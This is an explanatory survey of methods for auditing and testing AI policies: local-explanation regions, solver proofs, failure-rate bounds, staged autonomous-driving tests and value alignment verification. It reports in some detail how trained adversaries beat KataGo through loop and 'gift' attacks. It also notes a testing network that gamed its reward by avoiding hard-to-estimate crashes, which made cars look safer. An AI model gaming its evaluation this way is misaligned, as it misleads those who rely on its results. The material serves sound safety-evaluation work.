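In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation of a decision in state s as a pair (R, g). R is the region of states that the explanation covers, including s, and g is a simple rule that gives an output for every state in R. They consider classifiers with two outputs, which for a driving policy could be "brake" and "don't brake".

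Two numbers describe such an explanation. The local error is the probability that the rule and the policy π disagree in a state s′ drawn from the part of the state distribution inside the region:

error = Pr[ g(s′) ≠ π(s′) | s′ ∈ R ]

The other number, Pr[s′ ∈ R], is the coverage of this one explanation, meaning the share of the state distribution that lies in the region R.

Take the earlier policy that brakes only when someone is in the road and the car is within 30 metres, with states spread evenly over the last 50 metres and someone in the road in a tenth of them. If the rule is always "brake", the choice of region gives these results:

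| Region | Share of states | Error |
|---|---|---|
| This state only | close to 0% | 0% |
| Someone in the road, within 30 metres | 6% | 0% |
| Someone in the road, within 40 metres | 8% | 25% |
| Someone in the road, any distance | 10% | 40% |
| Every state | 100% | 94% |

A rule for a region of one state always has zero error because it only has to repeat the policy's action, but we learn nothing new from it. A rule for every state has to replace the whole policy. If a simple rule did this accurately, we could use it instead of the network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore don't treat covering a larger share of states as better in itself.

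A rule with a low error can also miss dangerous exceptions. The policy described earlier drives into pedestrians when its fault flag is on, yet the rule "brake" has an error of only 0.1 per cent in the region "someone in the road".

Few explanation methods state the region where their explanation holds. Anchors, a method for finding conditions under which a model's output rarely changes, gives a range for each feature and a constant output inside those ranges. LIME and gradient-based methods give a linear rule that is only implied to hold nearby. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude Shapley values because it is unclear what region or rule a set of scores corresponds to.

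### Checking explanations from a log

Suppose a manufacturer explains each of its cars' decisions but keeps the policy network secret. A passengers' group collects n independently sampled states, with the decision and the explanation for each. The group can't choose the states or run the policy. It wants to know what share of the explanations have an error above a limit such as 10 per cent.

To check an explanation, the group needs other sampled states from the same region. If the region has a share λ of the state distribution, about nλ of n samples will fall in it. For the 6 per cent region in the table, 1,000 samples give about 60 states, which is enough for a rough check. If the share is one in a million, the group will probably have only the explained state, where the manufacturer can easily make the rule match the decision. Collecting ten more states from that region would take about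 ten million samples.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no method of analyzing the log avoids this problem in general. Let λ now be the smallest share covered by any of the explanations. For every auditing method, there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method's estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time when it uses fewer than roughly 1/λ samples. The explanations can be as simple as a box with a constant output.

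The hard part of the proof is showing that an auditor with only one or two samples in each region can't succeed by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct classifiers for which a handful of samples from a region give no information about whether its explanation is good. They also show that a simple method succeeds with a number of samples proportional to 1/λ. The method splits the log in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other.

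Regions can be extremely small even for simple classifiers. In one example, the data lie on three spheres in d dimensions with the same centre. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the others are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The classifier outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. Suppose we explain its output at a point on the outer sphere using a ball as the region and a linear rule, which outputs +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. Whichever ball and rule we choose, either the error is at least 1/6 or the region's share is at most 3^(1−d).

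A large ball contains curved layers that a flat boundary can't separate. In a small enough ball the layers are nearly flat, but in high dimensions such a ball contains almost none of the data. With 3 dimensions, it contains at most one in nine data points; with 10, one in 19,683; and with 20, about one in 1.2 billion. In the 20-dimensional case, an auditor would have to collect at least about 1.2 billion samples to expect one in the ball.

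Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg designed this example to be difficult. They expect explanations of image classifiers to apply to similarly tiny regions, but they base this on published examples rather than measurements. They also think people could audit Anchors explanations when the data has few features, as it might for some simple control policies. Even then, a low error would not be enough to trust an explanation, because an explanation can match the model's outputs and still mislead in other ways.

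### Searching for the edge of the region

An auditor who can run the policy on chosen states doesn't have to wait for them to turn up in a log. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, take an existing explanation and search for the largest box around the explained state in which it remains accurate. Their measure of accuracy in a state s′ is

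1 − |π(s′) − g(s′)|

where π(s′) could be the policy's probability of braking and g(s′) the probability that the explanation predicts. They call this fidelity, though it measures how close the two numbers are in one state, not how often predictions are right. Every state in the box has to score at least a chosen threshold, which is 0.75 in their main experiments.

The search starts with a box and queries the model at points inside it. If all the points pass, it tries a larger box, at most twice as wide. If any point fails, it tries a box halfway between the box that failed and the last box that passed.

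A box passes when no query finds a violation, but there may still be one. Suppose violations take up a share F of the box's volume. Each uniformly random query misses them with probability 1 − F, so the chance that all Q queries miss is

(1 − F)^Q ≈ e^(−QF)

With 1,000 queries, the chance of missing a violating part that fills 1 per cent of the box is less than 0.005 per cent. If that part fills one millionth of the box, the chance of missing it is 99.9 per cent. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would take about three million queries.

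Parts this small arise easily when there are many features. If an explanation of a policy with 20 sensor readings fails only when every reading is in the upper half of its range, the violating part is 1/2²⁰ of the box, or about one millionth. Dhurandhar and colleagues also try an adaptive search that concentrates its queries around the least accurate points found so far. This helps if accuracy falls gradually towards the violation, but not if it drops suddenly.

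The share F is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the accuracies they observed, but a small pocket of violations may not show up in them. F is also a share of the box's volume, not of the state distribution, so a corner with a millionth of the volume could contain a state that comes up every day.

In their synthetic test, the model near the explained point equals the sum of its d features, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. If the box extends a distance w from the point in each direction, the largest gap between model and explanation is 0.25 × d × w, in the corners. Keeping the gap at or below 0.25 requires w to be at most 1/d, so the box extends 1 unit with one feature and 0.1 with ten. The model is linear from −2 to 2 in each feature, but with ten features the box fills about one ten-trillionth of that space.

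With ten features and 10,000 queries, two of the search strategies found the correct half-width of 0.1 on average, and the third found 0.117. A box that size violates the threshold only in two opposite corners, which together contain about one part in 44 million of its volume.

An explanation can be less accurate than another at the explained state and still hold over a wider area. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP by the size of the box around the explained point within which an explanation's accuracy score stays above a threshold, and found that LIME's boxes were typically much larger. For one credit applicant, LIME's explanation scored only 0.87 at the explained point, where SHAP's typically score 1, but it stayed above the threshold over a wider area. For another applicant, LIME's explanation was below the threshold even at the explained point and so had no box, while SHAP's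 had one.

If we know a limit on how fast the policy's output can change, we can prove without sampling that an explanation stays accurate near a given state. Suppose the probability of braking can change by at most 0.2 per metre, and the explanation's prediction by at most 0.05 per metre. If the two agree exactly at 15 metres, the gap between them can grow by at most 0.25 per metre, so the explanation is within 0.25 of the policy everywhere between 14 and 16 metres. If the only limit we can establish for the network is 20 per metre, the same 0.25 bound holds for little more than a centimetre on each side.

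### Checking every neighbouring state

If a state consists of a few whole numbers and categories, a program can check each nearby state. *STACHE* describes such a method for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Two states are neighbours if they differ only in one category or by one unit in one number.

The program starts from the explained state and runs the policy on its neighbours. If a neighbour gets the same action, the program adds it to the region and checks that state's neighbours too. If the action differs, the program marks the state as part of the boundary and doesn't continue from there. The program thus finds the whole connected region in which the action stays the same. It also finds the smallest changes that alter the action.

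Suppose the program explains why the policy brakes at 15 metres in the pedestrian crossing, which has 11,781 states. The region includes every distance up to 30 metres, all 21 speeds and all ten pedestrian positions, or 31 × 21 × 10 = 6,510 states. The program also runs the policy on 861 boundary states. The smallest change that alters the action is removing the pedestrian. Moving the car back beyond 30 metres also alters it but takes 16 steps, so someone who saw only the smallest change would not learn that distance matters.

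This region contains 55 per cent of all states but only about 6 per cent of the state distribution, because the road is usually empty. Some states in a region may never occur. Taxi, a game in which a taxi collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid, has 500 states, of which only 404 are reachable.

The size of a decision's region alone doesn't show whether the decision is good. A fully trained Taxi policy's decision to pick up its passenger had a region of three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Its decision to drive south in another state had a region of 125. An untrained policy's decision to drive into a wall had a region of nine. The pickup decision should have a small region because the taxi can pick up a passenger in only one place, and a policy can make the same bad decision in many states.

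The boundary is often more informative. In MiniGrid, a game in which the policy moves to a goal, *STACHE* reports that the region for one decision to move forward contained only two states. Shifting the starting position by one cell changed the action to a turn. This shows an engineer where to check for a fault, although the change may not be one, since a route has to turn somewhere.

This method finds every exception within its region, but the number of states to check grows quickly. With 20 numerical features, 982,729 states lie within five steps of the explained one. A faster version stops once it finds the nearest states with a different action, which still proves that the action is the same in every closer state. The user also has to choose the features and units. If the program records distance in whole metres, it can't detect a change of action that happens only between 15 and 16 metres.

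### Regions proved by a solver

A solver can check infinitely many states without listing them. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use one to prove that an explanation is *sufficient*. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if holding those features at their current values keeps the output the same, however the other features vary within a chosen range.

The program begins with all the features fixed. It then frees them one at a time, and the solver looks for values of the free features that change the output. If there are none, the feature stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again. For the car at 15 metres, the program would keep the pedestrian and the distance fixed and leave the speed and the weather free.

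These checks can take a very long time for large networks. Bassan and colleagues speed them up by merging neurons that behave alike, which produces a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. A proof for the small network therefore also holds for the original. If the solver finds a counterexample in the small network, the program tries it on the original. If the counterexample fails there, the program repeats the check with a slightly larger network.

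They compared their method with Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient features by sampling. On three sets of images, 25, 3 and 17 per cent of the explanations from Anchors were truly sufficient, as were 22, 0 and 6 per cent of those from SIS. Anchors is designed to find features that are only nearly sufficient, and some of the exceptions may be images that no camera would produce. Still, the results show how often a region that looks uniform in a sample contains exceptions. The proofs took much longer than sampling, averaging nearly three hours each for pictures of traffic signs, compared with 0.14 seconds for Anchors.

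A proved explanation of this kind can hold for infinitely many states and still cover a zero share of the state distribution. If distance is continuous, the probability that a car is exactly 15 metres from the crossing is zero, so a proof that holds only at 15 metres has a share of zero, whatever speeds and weather it allows. To be useful on the road, the proof has to allow some variation in the fixed features too, for example any distance from 14 to 16 metres.

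The structure of some networks also determines regions where an explanation holds exactly. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is exactly linear wherever the same neurons output zero. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use this property in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their program finds the inequalities that define the linear region around a given state, adds the condition that the chosen action still has the highest output, and removes any redundant inequalities. The explanation is exactly right throughout the resulting region.

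This region can be much smaller than the full area where the policy chooses the same action. A network with n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ linear regions, one for each combination of neurons switched on or off. That is about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons, though many of these combinations are impossible or very rare. To explain why the policy didn't take some other action, the program switches neurons on or off until it finds a region where the policy would take that action. It measures how close a region is by the number of neurons switched, so the region it finds may not require the smallest change to the car's situation.

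### Explaining several steps at once

The proofs so far concern single decisions. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends sufficient explanations to a run of k steps, using a model of which states can follow each state and action. The explanation is a set of features at each step that, if fixed, forces the policy to repeat all k actions.

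The model of the environment makes the explanations shorter. For example, if a robot's target never moves, fixing the target's position at the first step also fixes it at every later step. Explaining each step separately and combining the results is still valid, but it fixes more features than necessary.

The direct way to check a k-step run is to give the solver k linked copies of the network, which quickly becomes slow as k grows. Bassan and colleagues instead start with every feature fixed at every step, then free features in the first step, then the second, and so on. As long as all later steps are completely fixed, freeing a feature can't change any later action without also changing the current one, so each check needs only one copy of the network.

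On runs of up to 14 steps in a grid game, this took about one second on average, compared with about five minutes for the direct method. In one eight-step run, the states contained 64 feature values. Fixing five of them (some of the location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step) was enough to force the policy along the same path.

A proof that the policy will repeat its actions doesn't show that those actions are safe, so an equally short explanation might exist for a run that ends in a collision. Like other proofs that involve an environment, the proof holds only for the environment as modeled.

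### Why a proved region is not a claim about the whole policy

Suppose we prove that a car brakes for a single pedestrian at every distance up to 30 metres and at every speed. Another car could behave identically in all those states but accelerate whenever it sees two pedestrians, and the same proof would hold for both cars. If those states make up 6 per cent of all states and braking is always right in them, we can conclude that the policy acts wrongly in at most 94 per cent of states, which is a valid bound on the whole policy but too loose to be useful.

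Even a list of the features that matter in one state may not apply in others. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls a set of features globally sufficient if it is sufficient in every state. The pedestrian feature alone is sufficient to explain why the car holds its speed when the road is empty, and distance alone is sufficient when the car is 45 metres away. Neither is sufficient in every state, because the policy needs both to decide when to brake, so someone who generalised from the empty road would wrongly expect distance never to matter.

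If changing one feature, such as the fault flag, alters the action in even one state, every globally sufficient set must include that feature. To show that a feature can be left out, a solver has to rule out such a change in every state.

A globally sufficient set would support a claim about the whole policy, such as "the weather never affects its action", but it would not show which action the policy takes. A car that accelerates towards pedestrians within 30 metres, and otherwise holds its speed, has the same globally sufficient set as the one that brakes for them. To prove that the car brakes whenever it should, we would need to know both the features it uses and the action it takes, in regions that together include every state where someone is in its way.

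## What can the cases shown say about how often the policy fails?

Suppose a critical-state summary shows ten moments from a car's test drives, and the car makes a mistake in one of them. We can't conclude that it makes mistakes in 10 per cent of states, or even in 10 per cent of critical ones, because the program picked those ten moments out of 10,000 for their high scores. The mistake might be the only one, or there might be hundreds more among the rest. If the car makes no mistakes in the ten moments, we know just as little about the failure rate.

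To estimate the failure rate from the cases shown, we need to know how likely each case was to be selected. The simplest way to know this is to draw whole episodes at random, so that each situation comes up in testing as often as it does in use.

### A run without failures

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of episodes, and testers draw n episodes independently. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. For an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, we find the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

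(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

With ten clean episodes, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent. Ten clean drives, even if chosen at random, are therefore compatible with a car that fails on one drive in four. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean episodes.

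A policy also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 episodes has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74 per cent chance. If testers fix the number of episodes, n, in advance and see one failure, they can still state an upper bound on the failure rate, but it rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

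Ruling out a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of test cases. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that thinks a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not release a car that has more than one accident per 100 million miles, and by the formula it would need about 300 million miles without an accident to rule out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence.

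The formula counts independent episodes. A drive with 10,000 timesteps counts as one episode, because a road that is dry at one moment is nearly always dry at the next. The formula also assumes that the testers chose one policy before testing. If a company tests 50 policies that each fail once in 10,000 episodes, and runs each for 30,000 episodes, two or three will probably show no failures by luck. To keep the chance of this happening to any of the 50 below 5 per cent, the company would have to run about 69,000 episodes for each policy.

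### What happens when conditions change

The bound applies only to the state distribution the testers drew the episodes from. Suppose 3,000 clean drives show that a car fails on fewer than one drive in 1,000. Suppose also that one drive in 2,000 in the test region is icy. A car that crashes on every icy drive would satisfy this bound and have a 22 per cent chance of passing the test. In a region where one drive in ten is icy, it would crash on one drive in ten.

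We can still get a bound if we know how different the two regions are. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, so the bound becomes 3k/n. Ice is 200 times as common in the new region. If nothing else has increased by more than that, the 3,000 drives show that the car fails on fewer than 20 per cent of drives there, a bound too loose to be useful. If the new region has a situation that could not have come up in testing, such as meeting a tram, no value of k is large enough and the old tests give no bound.

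### Weighting the cases

Most situations drawn in random testing are easy. Testers can choose difficult situations more often and correct for this afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in use and q(x) how often testers draw it. Testers give each draw a weight of p(x)/q(x), then estimate the failure rate by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of all draws.

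Suppose a class of states has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in use, but testers draw from it 10 per cent of the time. Each such draw is weighted by 0.00001/0.1, or 1/10,000. In 1,000 draws, the policy fails 20 times, always in this class. The raw failure rate is 2 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 20 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or two failures in a million. Allowing for chance, the rate of failures from this class is probably between 1.1 and 2.9 in a million. Random testing would take about ten million episodes to produce 20 failures.

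The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate. This requires only that the testers have some chance of drawing every situation in which the policy might fail. If q(x) is zero for such a situation, its failures never enter the estimate, and no weight can correct for that. A summary that always shows the ten highest-scoring states gives every other state a probability of zero. To estimate a rate, the program would have to choose states at random, favouring high scores but giving every state some chance, and publish the probabilities it used.

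An unbiased estimate is right on average over many tests, but it can still be far too low in most of them. In the example, about 900 of the 1,000 draws came from outside the special class, and 900 draws without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 300 there. Suppose the policy fails in one in 10,000 of these ordinary states. About 91 per cent of tests would include no such failure, and their estimate would be around two in a million when the true rate is 50 times as high. In the other 9 per cent, a single ordinary failure, with a weight of 1.1, would raise the estimate to about one in 900, which is 11 times the true rate.

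Weighting therefore gives a precise rate for failures in the states the testers chose to concentrate on. To show that the other states add less than one failure in a million, they would need three million draws from those states without a failure, or some other reason to think failures don't happen there.

### Staging dangerous moments on the road

There is such a reason in traffic, since a car rarely collides with another vehicle unless that vehicle is close by and does something dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used this fact to test self-driving cars. They built a simulator in which the surrounding vehicles behave like the human drivers in large sets of recorded traffic. They then trained a network to take over one nearby vehicle at selected moments and, with a learned probability, make it do something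 dangerous, such as cutting in. A separate formula selected the moments by estimating the chance of a crash within about a second, so the selection did not depend on the policy's own estimate of which moments are critical.

Each weight is the human driver's probability of an action divided by the network's. If a human driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the network makes the vehicle do so half the time, a resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If an episode has several such moments, their weights multiply.

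On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in 0.32 per cent of staged 400-metre episodes, compared with about one in six million episodes in ordinary simulated traffic. After the staged results were weighted, the two crash rates agreed, as did the rates for different types of crash. Feng and colleagues could check this because they also ran 234 million ordinary episodes, which would have produced about 37 crashes. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent, ordinary testing needed 190 million episodes, while staged testing needed 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

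They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it. This took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than the more than 20 million each would have needed without staging. These tests used a simplified model of human driving.

As before, the estimate is unbiased only if every sequence of events that could lead to a crash in real traffic is also possible in the staged traffic. Feng and colleagues kept the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre between 0.001 and 0.999 so that ordinary behaviour never disappeared from the tests.

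Feng and colleagues also found that a badly trained testing network can make a car look safer than it is. One version of the network learned from episodes it had staged itself. If it stopped trying a manoeuvre that causes crashes, its training data would no longer include those crashes, and it would never learn to try the manoeuvre again. Its reward also penalised crashes with large weights, so it could earn more by avoiding the crashes that were hardest to estimate. The raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimates were too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that stages a dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

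All these rates depend on the model of human driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, the weights of those crashes are half what they should be. The model covers the road layout and other vehicles' movements but not the weather, so these tests would never include icy roads. On the tracks, the car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests did not show whether its cameras would have detected them.

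### Searching for a failure

Someone who only wants to know whether a policy ever fails doesn't need weights, because a single failure shows that it does, no matter how the tester found it.

Uesato and colleagues studied a policy that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing. After almost 300,000 training episodes, a typical version of the policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. Most testers stop much sooner and would conclude that the policy never falls.

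They instead trained a network to predict, from the starting position, whether the policy will fail. A policy that almost never fails provides too few failures to learn from, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, a program draws many starting positions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails.

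| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often the policy fails. They proved that the most efficient method is to draw each starting position in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. A position 100 times as risky as another should come up ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency. For the standing task, their estimate needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. This reduction is much smaller than the one for the search, because an estimate has to include every common kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first failure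 it finds.

The method relies on earlier versions of the policy failing in similar ways to the final one. If the predictor rates some dangerous positions as safe, the test will rarely include them and, with a limited number of episodes, will often underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues expect the predictor to rate safe positions as dangerous more often than the reverse, because it learned from weaker policies.

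They also tried a simpler search, which reran every starting position that had caused a failure during training. It often found failures much faster than random testing. But one of the five standing policies had learned to handle all these positions and still failed from others, so this search would never have found its failures.

### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

A game against an opponent who wants to win is harder to sample, because the opponent decides which situations come up. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than human professionals in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. This opponent plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network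 it can query, and learns only from its own moves.

The opponent gets KataGo to form a group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo does not recognise the danger in time. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches ahead, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The opponent is otherwise so weak that human amateurs can beat it, and a human expert has learned to carry out the same attack without a computer.

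KataGo's excellent results against other programs were correct. Loops of this kind are very rare when it plays itself, so they have almost no effect on its average performance, but they come up in nearly every game against this opponent. The k in the earlier bound is enormous here, and a failure rate too small to notice in one state distribution becomes 97 per cent in another.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

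From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its training games from positions with such loops. By May 2023, the new network could beat the original opponent without searching ahead, winning 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games. But after researchers trained the opponent further against this network, the opponent won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair. One was Wu's, with another year of training. In another, they alternated nine times between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. They also built a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way KataGo's network processes the board in small patches. They trained new opponents against each system:

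| System | New opponent's method | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | loop, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | loop, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | loop | 65,536 | 78% |

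The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the opponent in the first row won 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. But finding a new attack usually took much less computing power than training the defence. The opponent in the fifth row used less than 5 per cent as much as the system it beat.

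In the "gift" attack, which involves no loop, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's outputs in such positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently not learned that it sometimes decides the game. This resembles the fault flag on the driving policy, except that here the policy fails to use an input that it should use.

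Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of network. On 24 games from the original research, this reduced the original opponent's measured chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The earlier repairs show that resisting an old attack is much easier than resisting an opponent trained against the new network.

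In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. The size of the loop, the space inside it and the stones around it can combine in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover them all. KataGo is still improving, and its training site added a very strong new network in April 2026. But the site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, where loops are rare, so a higher rating is not evidence that the weakness has gone.

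### When a search finds nothing

Suppose someone trains an opponent against the newest network for a month, and the opponent never wins. How strongly this suggests that the network has no serious weakness depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Say we initially thought a serious weakness was 50 per cent likely. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the failed search lowers that probability to 9 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to 47 per cent.

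For random testing, we can calculate the chance of missing a failure from p and n. For a search, nobody knows the chance of success, and it is easy to overestimate. During Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the opponents from rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The opponent from round nine later beat all three versions, which anyone who had stopped searching earlier might have thought were robust. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier opponents had got stuck on poor strategies and that the three versions were no more robust than the final one.

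A successful search can mislead in a similar way if people assume the failure it found is the only one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that an opponent will probably find one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and then focus on exploiting them, since it has little reason to look for others. Fixing those flaws makes that opponent lose but leaves the undiscovered ones.

The number of games in a search is also a poor guide to how thorough it was. Ten thousand games against a trained opponent might all be slight variations on one position, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single game. The 3/n formula, which bounds the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 after ten thousand randomly drawn episodes without a failure, doesn't apply to these games because the opponent chose its moves in each one using what it had learned from earlier games.

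Uesato and colleagues suggest guarding against a poor search by running random episodes alongside the weighted ones, which at most doubles the number of episodes. If 10,000 of 20,000 episodes are random and none of them fails, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, however badly the search worked, as long as the policy meets the same state distribution in use as in testing.

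## When do a few correct answers settle the rest?

Random episodes can show that a policy rarely fails, but they cannot rule out failure entirely. We can conclude that it never fails only if its behavior in the tested states determines its behavior in all the others.

### Policies that agree on every test

For any finite set of tested states, a second policy can match the first in those states and act differently everywhere else. The pedestrian crossing has 11,781 states and three actions, so testing 10,000 states leaves 1,781 where the policy could take any of the three. This means 3^1,781 policies, a number with 850 digits, match every test, including some that accelerate towards every pedestrian in the untested states.

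Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this argument as a theorem and illustrates it with a grid where an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge. One policy avoids lava, while another follows the guardrails and fails without them. Both pass every test, but only half the layouts in use have guardrails. Testing another 1,000 layouts with guardrails would not tell the policies apart.

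One might object that training would never produce a policy that behaves well in exactly the states somebody happened to test. This is usually reasonable, but it is an assumption about which policies are possible, and the test results alone can't justify it. Santos-Grueiro's theorem likewise applies only if the possible policies include two that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere. To prove what a policy does in untested states, we have to rule out such pairs. (A proof that the outcome is safe whatever the policy does in those states needs no such assumption.)

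### How many tests smoothness requires

The simplest assumption is that a policy acts alike in similar states. Suppose each state feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the policy's action can't change while every feature stays within 0.05 of a tested point. With one feature, each test settles an interval 0.1 wide, so ten tests are enough. With two features, each test settles a square, and we need 10 × 10 = 100 tests. With ten features, we need 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. At one test per millisecond, that would take 116 days, and testing a policy with 20 features would take about 3 billion years.

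Even this is optimistic, because the assumption can't hold around every point unless the policy always takes the same action. A policy that brakes in some states and not in others has to switch somewhere. A more realistic version uses the gap between the network's scores for its chosen action and the next best one. If the gap is 1 at a tested point and can shrink by at most 20 per unit of distance, the action stays the same within a distance of 0.05 from that point. Near a switch, the gap is close to zero, so each test settles a much smaller region.

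Smoothness lets us generalize from a tested state only to similar states. To generalize from a few tests to very different states, we need an assumption about why the policy acts as it does.

### An agent that maximises a reward

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short list of questions that shows whether an agent shares its tester's values. They call an agent *value aligned* if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function in every state.

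Their exact test assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal for some reward function. By itself, this rules out nothing. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is optimal, so any policy counts as rational. Brown and colleagues therefore also assume that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features that it shares with the tester:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

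Each φ is a feature of the state, such as whether the agent is in water, and each w is a weight. The tester knows the features and how the environment works but not the agent's weights. The tester therefore has to find out enough about the k weights, instead of asking what the agent does in every state.

One way is to ask which of two routes the agent prefers. Let Φ(A) be the list of feature totals along route A, with later steps discounted. The agent's return from A is w·Φ(A), which multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. If it prefers A to B, then

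w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and this inequality keeps only the points on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat boundary, and the region on one side is called a half-space. Each answer cuts away more of the possible weights. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses similar cuts to learn a person's reward from batches of answers, and guarantees that the true reward remains among the candidates if every answer is correct.

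To pass, the agent's weights must satisfy one inequality for each wrong action in each state, requiring the tester's optimal action to have a higher value than the wrong one. If all of these hold, any policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the tester. The inequalities must be strict because an agent whose weights are all zero values every action equally, so wrong actions are also optimal for it.

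Even a small grid gives dozens of inequalities. Most of them follow from the others, and linear programming, a standard calculation, can remove them. The tester only needs questions that establish the inequalities that remain.

### Two questions on an island

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, an agent must reach a green cell on an island. The tester's reward is 50 for the green cell, −1 for each white land cell and −50 for each blue water cell. Two questions are enough to verify any rational agent that uses these features. One checks whether the agent would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other checks whether it would rather visit white cells than blue ones.

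A simplified version, with no discounting and every route ending at the goal, shows how two answers can settle so much. Let x be the agent's reward for a land cell and y its reward for a water cell. If the agent prefers a direct route to one with two extra land cells, then 2x < 0, so x is negative. If it prefers a dry route to an equally long one with a water cell in place of a land cell, then y < x. Now take any wrong move that adds m land cells to the route and replaces n land cells with water. It changes the return by

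mx + n(y − x)

This is negative for every such move, however large the island is, so the agent will never make one.

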